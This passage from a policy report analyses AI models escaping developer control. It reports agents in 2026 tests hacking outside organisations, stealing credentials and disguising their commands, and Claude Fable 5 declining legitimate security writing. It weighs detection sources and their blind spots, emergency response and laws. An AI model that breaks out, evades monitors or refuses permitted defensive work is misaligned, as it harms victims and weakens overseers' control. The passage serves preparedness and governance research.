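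PyPI, the public registry where Claude had uploaded its malicious package, responded most quickly, automatically removing the package after about an hour. But PyPI could not tell that the uploader was an AI model under test at Anthropic, and Anthropic did not learn of the upload until July. Detecting harmful behaviour quickly does little to reveal an escape if nobody connects the behaviour with its source.

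Developers might notice an escape sooner than they noticed these incidents, because they guard weights more closely than ordinary test machines. If they did not, a delay like the nine days in the Hugging Face case could be long enough for the weights to be copied out. In nine days, a server limited to one megabyte of outgoing data per second can send about 780 gigabytes, which is more than the size of a compressed model with a trillion weights. The search would also be harder after an escape, because the developer would no longer have transcripts of what the copy did.

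### Krueger's demand for proof

After the Hugging Face incident, the AI safety researcher David Krueger demanded that OpenAI show no copy of its model was still running on someone else's computer, and that developers do the same after every break-out. He wanted this check even though he thought an escape was fairly unlikely. Other dangerous industries have to support their safety claims with detailed evidence, and the public had little reason to rely on OpenAI's assurance because the company had taken days to notice the break-out.

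Critics of the demand reply that a break-out hardly changes the chance of an escape, because the model's weights are stored on separate, better guarded machines. To reach them, an agent would have to move through the company's own network, where it should set off more alarms than it would by attacking outside systems.

July's events support both sides. The alert that exposed the agents did come from activity inside OpenAI's network. But by then they had held a stolen key for six days that could make them administrators of the shared service. On the day of the alert they also read 956 stored secrets, which according to Axios included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that every internal barrier held, though none of this is evidence that the agents reached the weights.

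OpenAI's public statements do not settle whether the weights left the company. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying the model had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted". These steps, like the encryption key change OpenAI has begun, affect only the copies it still has. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' activity in great detail but does not state that the weights stayed inside the company.

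The outside reviews left the question open too. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, not the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI says in "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" that it worked with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done in its network. But OpenAI's report also says the company hired such experts to assist its lawyers, and the report does not include their findings in full. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

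Anthropic gave a more direct answer about its own incidents, stating that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of them and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. Krueger wants this kind of statement, though outsiders would need the network records to verify it.

Records of outgoing traffic could provide the strongest evidence of whether a copy left. If a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the servers that hold them sent out only 60 gigabytes in the whole period, no complete copy can have left through the network. This reasoning works only if the records come from equipment that the agents could not reach. A developer that regularly moves weights between data centres would also have to account for each transfer. Investigators would need to list every place where the weights were stored and every account that read them. They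 would also need to check for unexplained use of the developer's inference servers, in case only the harness had left. An independent expert could review all this without seeing the weights.

Even complete records could not prove that no model had escaped, but they could greatly lower the estimated chance of it. If the chance of an escape is 1 percent beforehand and the checks would reveal 90 percent of escapes, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If the checks would reveal only 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 0.9 percent. A developer that reports no evidence of an escape should therefore explain how likely its checks were to find any. Krueger's demand is reasonable in this form. Separate systems justify a low starting estimate, but they do not replace the checks.

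### What each source of evidence can reveal

Once a copy has escaped, the developer's records are only one source of evidence about it, and each of the main sources covers a different stage of the copy's existence.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' records of weight access | A copy leaving, possibly before it runs anywhere | Everything after it has left, and all open-weight models |
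| Compute providers' usage data | Long, heavy use of AI chips, and the account that rents them | Privately owned hardware, and usually what a customer's programs are doing |
| Payment records | Links between accounts, and perhaps a human sponsor | Copies on stolen hardware, which pay nothing |
| Decoy systems | Attackers' methods, often early | Copies that attack nothing, and usually the attacker's identity |
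| Victims' reports | Actual damage, and traces of how it happened | Intrusions that victims overlook or keep quiet about |
| Shared threat intelligence | Connections between incidents at different organisations | Anything that no participant has noticed and passed on |

Developers' records are the only source likely to give a warning before harm occurs. OpenAI is adding tools that look for unusual volumes of outgoing data, and tripwires, hidden traps that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Both would also help against human thieves, so the developer does not have to predict which kind of escape will happen.

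Compute providers hold a lot of data but may find it hard to interpret. One of the machines from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face belonged to a customer of the compute provider Modal Labs. The agents had first run their own code there on 9 July. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technology chief confirmed on 28 July that an agent had broken into a customer's assets. The customer's program had been open to anyone on the internet and Modal's own platform remained secure, so a provider that watches only for attacks on its platform would have had nothing to report.

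Decoys produce few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. The chance that an attacker reaches one depends on how many machines the attacker tries. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets. If one machine in 10,000 were a decoy, a scan of that size would have about a 59 percent chance of reaching at least one. The decoy's operators would then know that somebody was attacking, but would need other evidence to establish that the attacker was an escaped model.

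Victims more often have that kind of evidence, if they notice the intrusion. Sharing intelligence helps most when several organisations each have part of the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did, but they have to know whom to ask. Hugging Face had no particular reason to send OpenAI its list of stolen credentials until OpenAI called.

Combining sources would make a single discovery less alarming. If each of the six sources had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing a given copy, together they would have a 47 percent chance. If every total number of copies were considered equally likely beforehand, finding exactly one would then imply about 2 others, compared with 18 with a single source. The real improvement would be smaller because the sources overlap. For example, decoys and victims' reports both depend on a copy attacking something.

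The overlap between two searches can help investigators estimate how many copies they have missed. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that compute providers find 12 copies and a separate search through threat intelligence finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The second search found a third of the copies on the first list, so it probably found about a third of all copies. Since it found 10, the total is about 30. The two lists contain 18 different copies, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. However, if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous copies, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

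## The first days after a copy is confirmed

Searchers have their best chance of removing every copy in the first weeks, so the people in charge must make their main decisions before anyone knows how many copies exist. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the model spreads. At the invented rates used earlier, the number of copies grows by about 11 percent in a week, whereas copies of a small model that double every three days would multiply fivefold.

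### Who declares an emergency

The developer will often be the first to know for certain, because it can compare the copy's weights with its own. It can act at once on its own systems, but it cannot give orders to anyone else and may lose customers by raising the alarm. A government can order compute providers in its territory to act, though its officials would depend on the developer for most technical facts. It therefore makes sense for the developer to report the copy and for a named official to declare the emergency. If the declaration lapsed after a few days unless renewed, the official would risk less by acting early.

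*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control, and detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A year later, governments still depended partly on companies' goodwill. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

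An agreed scale of severity could provide the missing threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a scale for loss of control that runs from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). An incident reaches level 2 when a worrying type of behaviour, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission, moves from a test environment to real systems and there are several documented cases of it.

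IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigns level 2 to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Claude's intrusions into three organisations and the misconduct in AISI's tests. In each case, agents acted on real systems and acquired resources without permission. IST was most concerned about the AISI case because it combined hacking with manipulation of people.

IST's essay does not rate an escaped copy, but a confirmed one should rank above level 2. The organisations behind the summer's incidents could stop their agents once they noticed them, whereas nobody accountable can stop an uncontrolled copy. A lone copy that escaped by itself would probably belong at level 3 or 4, since the developer would still control every other instance. Level 5 would fit a population that replaces copies faster than searchers can remove them. A gang's stolen copy is harder to place because IST's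 indicators describe misbehaviour by the AI, but this copy might do exactly what the gang tells it. It could still be just as urgent, so officials should not base their response on the level alone.

### Plans and rehearsals

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide. Participants wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also expected to need AI companies' help to analyse the agents.

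Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats, and the scenario was far worse than one copy on a rented server. The exercises are therefore better evidence of missing preparations than of how a government would handle a milder case. IST's own exercises in April and June 2025, set at a frontier AI company, also pointed to missing preparations, since monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

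*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. It infers that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. This is plausible, but listing AI incidents does not settle who would do what after a model escapes.

### Whom to tell, and when

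The developer should first tell those who can act on the news: the government, compute providers, organisations the copy has broken into, and the makers of any software it exploits. OpenAI followed roughly this order in July. It told JFrog about a weakness in JFrog's software on 6 July, and informed Hugging Face two weeks later, a day before it told the public.

Telling the public at once would let any owner of suitable hardware check for a copy, and victims might recognise attacks they had blamed on ordinary criminals. But the copy, or whoever holds it, could also read the announcement and respond to it. This happened with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. After its opponents announced how they would block it, the worm's author changed it to get around them, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by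 the US Department of Homeland Security. Criminals also exploited public fear by selling fake removal tools.

Participants in two of RAND's exercises worried about panic and people taking action against the AI themselves. Secrecy would not prevent this for long. If a developer privately alerts 20 compute providers, and each has a 5 percent chance per day of leaking the news, the chance that it stays secret for two days is only about 13 percent (0.95⁴⁰). Giving the providers a head start of a day or so is probably worthwhile if officials have a public statement ready. The statement should tell owners what signs to check for but not reveal how the search works. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats the choice of spokesperson as an unsolved problem, because false messages would be circulating at the same time.

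### What to switch off

Responders have to decide whether to stop the copy immediately or watch it first. Watching could reveal who pays for it and where other copies are running. At the hypothetical rate of one new copy every two weeks, a day's delay adds 0.07 copies on average, so waiting would be worthwhile if it had, say, a 30 percent chance of exposing another copy. But this calculation leaves out the harm the copy could do in the meantime. If it could enter a hospital's network that day, responders should cut its connections at once. They can preserve the evidence by not wiping the machine. On 5 July, OpenAI similarly shut down the shared service that its agents had compromised, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

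Responders also need an order for taking wider measures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental incidents, in which interactions between systems get out of control, from adversarial ones, in which an AI works against people's efforts to regain control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Against an adversary, people would authorise harsher measures step by step, starting with closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using other AI systems against the rogue AI. If that failed, they could cut networks and deny the rogue AI computing power, and in the worst case shut down electricity and other critical infrastructure.

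One confirmed copy justifies only the mildest of these steps, because a network shutdown would mostly harm people whose machines had never run a copy. RAND's participants also looked for measures that would be right whoever was behind an attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Some also wanted to switch off vulnerable equipment, but did not know which was most at risk or whether the government could switch it off selectively.

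Gruetzemacher argues that containment alone is not enough, because a hostile system may leave dormant copies that restart when restrictions end. Responders should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify reopening a network. The standard has to be a low enough risk rather than certainty that no copies remain.

### Whether to suspend the same model elsewhere

If a copy escaped by itself, other instances of the model might also escape, so suspending the model everywhere would be safest for the developer's own systems. But suspension would cut off customers, including people using the model to defend their networks, and would not affect the escaped copy.

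A developer can reduce this conflict by checking what each instance can access. An agent that writes software inside the company may be able to reach systems close to the weights, while a customer's chatbot normally can't. The developer could then suspend internal agents at once and keep the public service running with closer monitoring, unless it found similar behaviour there.

OpenAI made a similar distinction after the Hugging Face attack. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, stayed on the market with safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI took five days to halt the research model and its derivatives after linking its agents to the attack, which would be slow if instances might be copying their own weights.

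The company's other measures are the nearest precedent for a response to an escape, but most would do nothing about a copy outside.

| OpenAI's step | Effect on models it still held | Effect on a copy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Ended the break-in | None |
| Locked away the weights and began changing their encryption keys | Made a later escape harder | None |
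| Held back a large training run until 28 August | Gave staff time to improve security | None, and the copy stays close to the frontier for longer |
| Extended monitoring of models' reasoning | Should reveal misconduct sooner | None, because the copy's reasoning no longer passes through OpenAI |
| Told other companies about stolen credentials and software weaknesses | Closed routes out of its systems | Closes the same routes to the copy wherever people make the repairs |

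Of these measures, only sharing information would help against the copy. The others would still be worth taking, since a second escape would make the search harder. OpenAI's delay served its purpose because the large training run restarted under new safety and security requirements. After an escape, a developer would also have to justify a pause by the requirements it puts in place before work resumes, because stopping training does not help anyone find the copy.

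When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Suppose that 5 percent of such alarms are real and each pause costs $200,000. The rule saves money on balance if a pause prevents more than $4 million of harm in the average real case. That is a low threshold for an attempt to copy out a frontier model's weights, so a developer should accept many false alarms. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and on rules for who may halt an activity, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

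*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A switch in the developer's data centre, like OpenAI's Control Room, would stop only the instances still running there.

### Who leads across borders

The government of the developer's home country is the obvious candidate to lead, because it has authority over the company that knows the model best and can share the information others need to recognise a copy. But other governments, especially rivals, may suspect that a request to search their data centres is a cover for spying. An international body would attract less suspicion but could not order compute providers to act.

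RAND's participants chose partners based on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to prepare for conflict and cooperate closely at the same time. A government that finds a copy of its own country's model could reduce the risk of being blamed for the copy's attacks by showing other governments the evidence early.

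Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests using existing institutions, which can act without waiting for a treaty. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. These steps would establish whom to call and how to share warnings, but each country would still have to carry out the shutdowns on its own territory.

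### The Conficker precedent

The Conficker worm tested how well people in many countries could work together against self-spreading software. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows vulnerability four weeks before the worm appeared, but according to the security firm Qualys, about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Another firm, F-Secure, estimated that infections peaked at 15 million. Others thought this too high, though nearly everyone accepted a figure above five million.

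Each computer infected with the Conficker worm checked a daily list of 250 web addresses for instructions from the worm's author. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register or block the addresses before the author used them. They formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, antivirus companies and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The group had no official sponsor. The containment effort lasted nearly a year (ICANN, 2010).

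In early 2009 the author released a version with 50,000 possible addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the addresses a day. If the author got one address a day past the group, about 1 percent of infected machines would reach it each day, and about 26 percent would do so at least once in 30 days. With the old list, every machine could have reached a single missed address. But the new version also let infected computers update one another without using the list.

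The group overstates its success when it counts keeping the author from controlling the infected machines as its biggest achievement. Nearly a million of them received the new version despite the blocking, and in April 2009 some of these installed a program that tricked people into buying fake antivirus software. No attack on critical infrastructure followed, but that may be because the author lost interest or was scared off by the publicity.

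The cleanup went much worse. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried one of its early versions. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an undated archive compiled in 2011 or later, reports that infected machines appeared daily in more than 12,000 networks. The working group had made the worm much less useful to its author but had not removed it, even though a fix had existed from the start.

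Money and stamina also mattered. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye used the same method of registering addresses against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. FireEye kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could not afford to continue. Members of the Conficker group later recommended having a small paid staff and a plan for a long campaign from the start. An official who declares an emergency over an escaped model should therefore secure funding for months of searching, even if the declaration lasts only days.

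A frontier model differs from Conficker in ways that both help and hurt defenders. Conficker was small, ran on ordinary computers and used little of their power, so owners rarely noticed it. A frontier model needs scarce chips, which makes it much easier to find. A worm carrying a small open-weight model would be closer to Conficker in how hard it is to notice.

But Conficker depended on its author for new instructions and new versions, so blocking the addresses left most infected machines without further instructions. An AI agent can choose its next action itself and change its approach within minutes, whereas Conficker's author took four and a half months to release five versions. Nor can anyone predict an agent's choices as exactly as researchers could calculate the worm's addresses in advance. Blocking communication would therefore work better against a gang directing stolen copies than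 against copies acting alone.

### Extreme measures

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government.

| Option | Expected effect | Side damage | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
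| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Might destroy electronics, but buildings offer protection | Loss of electricity and communications, possible nuclear war | Weapons exist, but wide coverage could take hundreds |
| Global internet shutdown | Slows spreading and coordination, deletes no copies | Disrupts finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | A complete shutdown is probably impossible |
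| "Digital vermin", self-copying programs that use up computing power | Might starve the AI of hardware | Takes hardware from everyone else and may be hard to stop | Speculative |
| AI that hunts and deletes the rogue AI | Might remove it | Could itself escape control | Speculative, but relatively promising |

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that causes damaging voltages in wires. Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it too. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

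Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has many alternative routes. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, operate the root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Switching these off would stop most lookups after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. But it would also prevent the people searching for copies from working together, and copies already running could continue on their own machines.

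AI hunters would have more computing power than the copy, because defenders could give them whole data centres. But they may need as much independence as the copy to defeat it, and people might then lose control of them too. Hunters that searched machines only with the owners' consent would be less dangerous and would not have to break into anything. They could be useful even against a few copies, although they could not search a criminal's own hardware.

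If a global shutdown is certain to cause damage *D* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it is justified only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as *D*. A few copies of a current frontier model do not come close to justifying that, especially when cutting power to one data centre might stop them. Vermeer likewise prefers local measures when responders know the targets.

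Preparation can reduce *D*. Gruetzemacher recommends backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that leaders could order a shutdown without causing a second disaster. These supplies would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Vermeer concludes that none of the extreme options is reliable and puts more weight on preventing a crisis and planning coordinated responses with other countries in advance.

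## Lasting rules for a world where copies circulate

Emergency measures expire after days or weeks, but copies may circulate for years, as the Conficker worm did. Managing them would require permanent rules about who may rent computing power, who is responsible for an agent's actions, and who must report escaped copies. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 cover little of this, because lawmakers wrote them for developers that still control their models.

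### An escaped copy under existing law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Four kinds of event count:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it results in death or bodily injury
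2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it

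If a gang stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until the theft had led to an injury or a catastrophe. The developer might have to report sooner if the model had copied itself out and deceived the developer while doing so. The reporting duty would therefore depend on how the copy got out, which investigators may need weeks to determine.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final form of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define incidents the same way but set shorter deadlines. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, notes that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered a report under any of the three laws. This is clearly right for the categories that require injury or catastrophe. The deception category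 is more debatable, because OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, and Wijk and colleagues later found that some of the agents had disguised their commands.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds detail. Signatories promise to file a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code's examples of such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The promise also covers cases where they only reasonably suspect a breach, and cases where an outsider steals the weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains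 that regulators will presume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code.

The Code has two weak points. It gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that an escape that has not yet caused such harm is not a serious incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code also treats an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so the regular updates it requires could stop while a copy is still running.

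The US executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order bars using this framework as a basis for mandatory licensing, and it creates no duty to report incidents.

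| Rule | Who must report | Does an escape count if it has hurt nobody? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Only if it meets the test for deception | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers whose models have a link to the state | Only if it meets the test for deception | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Only if it meets the test for deception | 72 hours |
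| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Disputed | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Providers that signed it | Yes, by the Code's own wording | 5 days |
| US executive order (in force) | Nobody | No | None |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In other cases, California allows 15 days, which is a long time for software. If the number of copies of a small model doubled every three days, it would grow by a factor of 32 in 15 days, about 3 in five days and 2 in 72 hours.

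None of these rules requires a compute provider or the owner of a hijacked machine to report a copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or use other people's models are not frontier developers. A gang that retrained a stolen model would not be one either, because the definition counts only the computing power a person has used or intends to use. The three states do let any member of the public report an incident, so a host that found a copy could report it through that channel.

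Foreign developers are harder to regulate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's legislators meant their law to apply outside the state, while New York's covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. An escaped copy on a server in New York might meet that condition, but the duty to report would still fall on the developer. If that developer were a Chinese company with no American business, New York would struggle to collect a fine. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but it is less clear how they apply to a model that escapes before release.

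The American fines are small. They apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in that group. In the EU the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has also been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But the responsible unit had only 36 staff, according to The Next Web.

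### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Copies can last only while they have processors to run on, so compute providers could do more than anyone else to remove copies on rented hardware. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers verify who rents large amounts of computing power and report risky uses to the government, much as banks must know their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for foreign customers in January 2024.

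The reporting duties in these proposals were meant to reveal people training powerful new models, which takes a vast amount of computing. Running an escaped copy takes far less. Thirteen H100 chips at full speed would need more than a century to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a copy would never come near a reporting threshold that high. A rule aimed at copies would have to cover any customer who keeps enough chips for a large model running for weeks, as thousands of ordinary businesses do. Usage reports would therefore rarely expose a copy by themselves, but they would give investigators a list to search once they had a clue from elsewhere.

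Verifying identities need not be expensive if providers check only large customers. At the 20 percent margin assumed earlier, a $500 investigation of a customer who pays $38,000 a month would take less than 7 percent of the provider's first-month profit from that customer. The same check on a student who rents one chip for an afternoon would cost many times the rent.

Lenient customer checks by every provider would probably achieve more than strict checks in a few countries, because if nine providers in ten turned suspicious customers away, the tenth could still host them all. Even universal checks would miss copies on stolen hardware. They would also let human sponsors through, although the provider would then have a name to give to the police.

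### Identifiers and owners for agents

Much of the harm from escaped copies would come from their dealings with other agents, websites and people. Since 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed that AI agents carry identifiers that show they are AI systems and can link them to the person or company responsible. A website's operator could then admit identified agents, restrict unidentified ones, and know whom to contact after an accident.

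An escaped copy would have no valid identifier of its own, but that would make it stand out only if nearly all legitimate agents had one. Suppose a million legitimate agents and ten escaped copies are active. If 95 percent of the legitimate agents have identifiers, the copies are hidden among 50,000 legitimate agents without them. At 99.9 percent, that number falls to 1,000.

A copy could also use somebody else's identifier. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, several agents reused login details that earlier agents had left behind. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to tie each machine identity to one system, purpose, owner and period of authorisation. The time limit is the easiest part to enforce. An identifier stolen at a random moment remains usable for six months on average if identifiers last a year, but for about twelve hours if they last a day.

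The firm also recommends keeping records that agents cannot change. The agent in those tests had edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless, so investigators relied on records kept elsewhere. Separate logs are a modest expense for a large company, but small firms would probably buy them from whoever supplies their agents, which would make them more dependent on that supplier.

Identifiers would fail if an agent could pass as a person. Websites could prevent this by making every visitor prove that they are human, but people would then lose their anonymity.

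### Liability and insurance

If incentives decide how long copies last, that suggests making somebody pay for the damage the copies cause. None of the three state laws gives victims a new right to sue, although New York's leaves existing duties under other laws in place. Victims would have to rely on older law, such as the statutes against unauthorised access to computers or, if the victim is a platform, its terms of use. Courts would have to decide whether a developer that guarded its weights badly is responsible for what a thief, or the model itself, later did with them. The executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a gang with a stolen copy, but if a copy escaped by itself, there might be nobody to prosecute.

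Liability is also a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a 0.1 percent chance per year that an escape causes $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would prevent $50 million a year in expected damage.

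Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $50 billion, and the insurer charged $50 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, the safeguard would pay for itself. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, mentions insurance premiums based on audits of each company's risks, modeled on the nuclear industry, as one way to give laboratories an incentive to be cautious.

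Insurers would struggle to set a price because they have no history of claims from escaped frontier models, and the claims could all arrive at once. Developers might have to share the largest losses in a common pool, as American nuclear operators do, with the government covering any damage beyond it. Insurance would also do little for victims of a copy whose origin nobody could establish, since they would not know which developer's insurer to ask.

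### Protected reports

Developers have less reason to hide an escape if they can report it confidentially. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but neither the laws nor the Commission promises lighter punishment. In American aviation, the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional, noncriminal violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. A similar rule for escapes could waive fines for a company that reported promptly, while leaving it liable to victims.

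When incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check how a company behaved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission would not disclose when it had received that report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay. Publishing the dates of reports, but not their technical contents, would solve this with little harm to security.

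Employees are the other likely source of a report. California's new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed a terabyte of data leaving the company's network might not be covered. Older California law protects employees who report violations of the law, but a quiet escape may not break any law. California and Illinois also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

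### Better models and faster repairs for defenders

Giving defenders strong models would raise the removal rate and reduce the harm that each copy does. Bailey explains that the American models refused to help Hugging Face because investigating an intrusion requires showing the model real attack code, which safety filters don't distinguish from launching an attack. Even writing about the subject can trigger such limits. Schneier reports in a Foreign Policy essay that Claude Fable 5 declined to edit it and passed the job to a weaker model.

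The executive order supports wider access by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. A large programme would almost certainly have leaks. If 5,000 organisations took part and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker in, there would be five such cases a year on average. A developer can close a leaking account if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

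Bailey prefers open-weight models, which defenders can run privately without depending on a company that may refuse legitimate work or change its rules. This is an advantage during an attack, when a hospital may not want to send its patients' data to an outside server. But attackers can download these models too, and nobody can then take them back. Approved accounts on the developer's servers are therefore safer for the strongest models, with open-weight models that are a few months behind as a backup.

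Repairing software flaws faster helps whether the attacker is an escaped copy, a gang or a government. It reduces the number of machines a copy can take over, which lowers the acquisition rate. The executive order creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

Repairs have to keep up with the discovery of flaws. Suppose somebody finds a serious flaw in an organisation's software every 60 days on average, at random times, and each flaw takes 30 days to fix. The organisation then has at least one open flaw about 39 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time to 10 days lowers this to 15 percent. But if AI makes discovery four times as fast, the share rises to 86 percent with 30-day repairs and 49 percent with 10-day repairs.

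Hasty patches can break the systems they are meant to protect, and a hospital cannot always stop a machine to update it. The clearinghouse's list of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to an attacker. The order makes participation voluntary for industry, so the clearinghouse may miss the small organisations that never update their computers.

### Notification across borders

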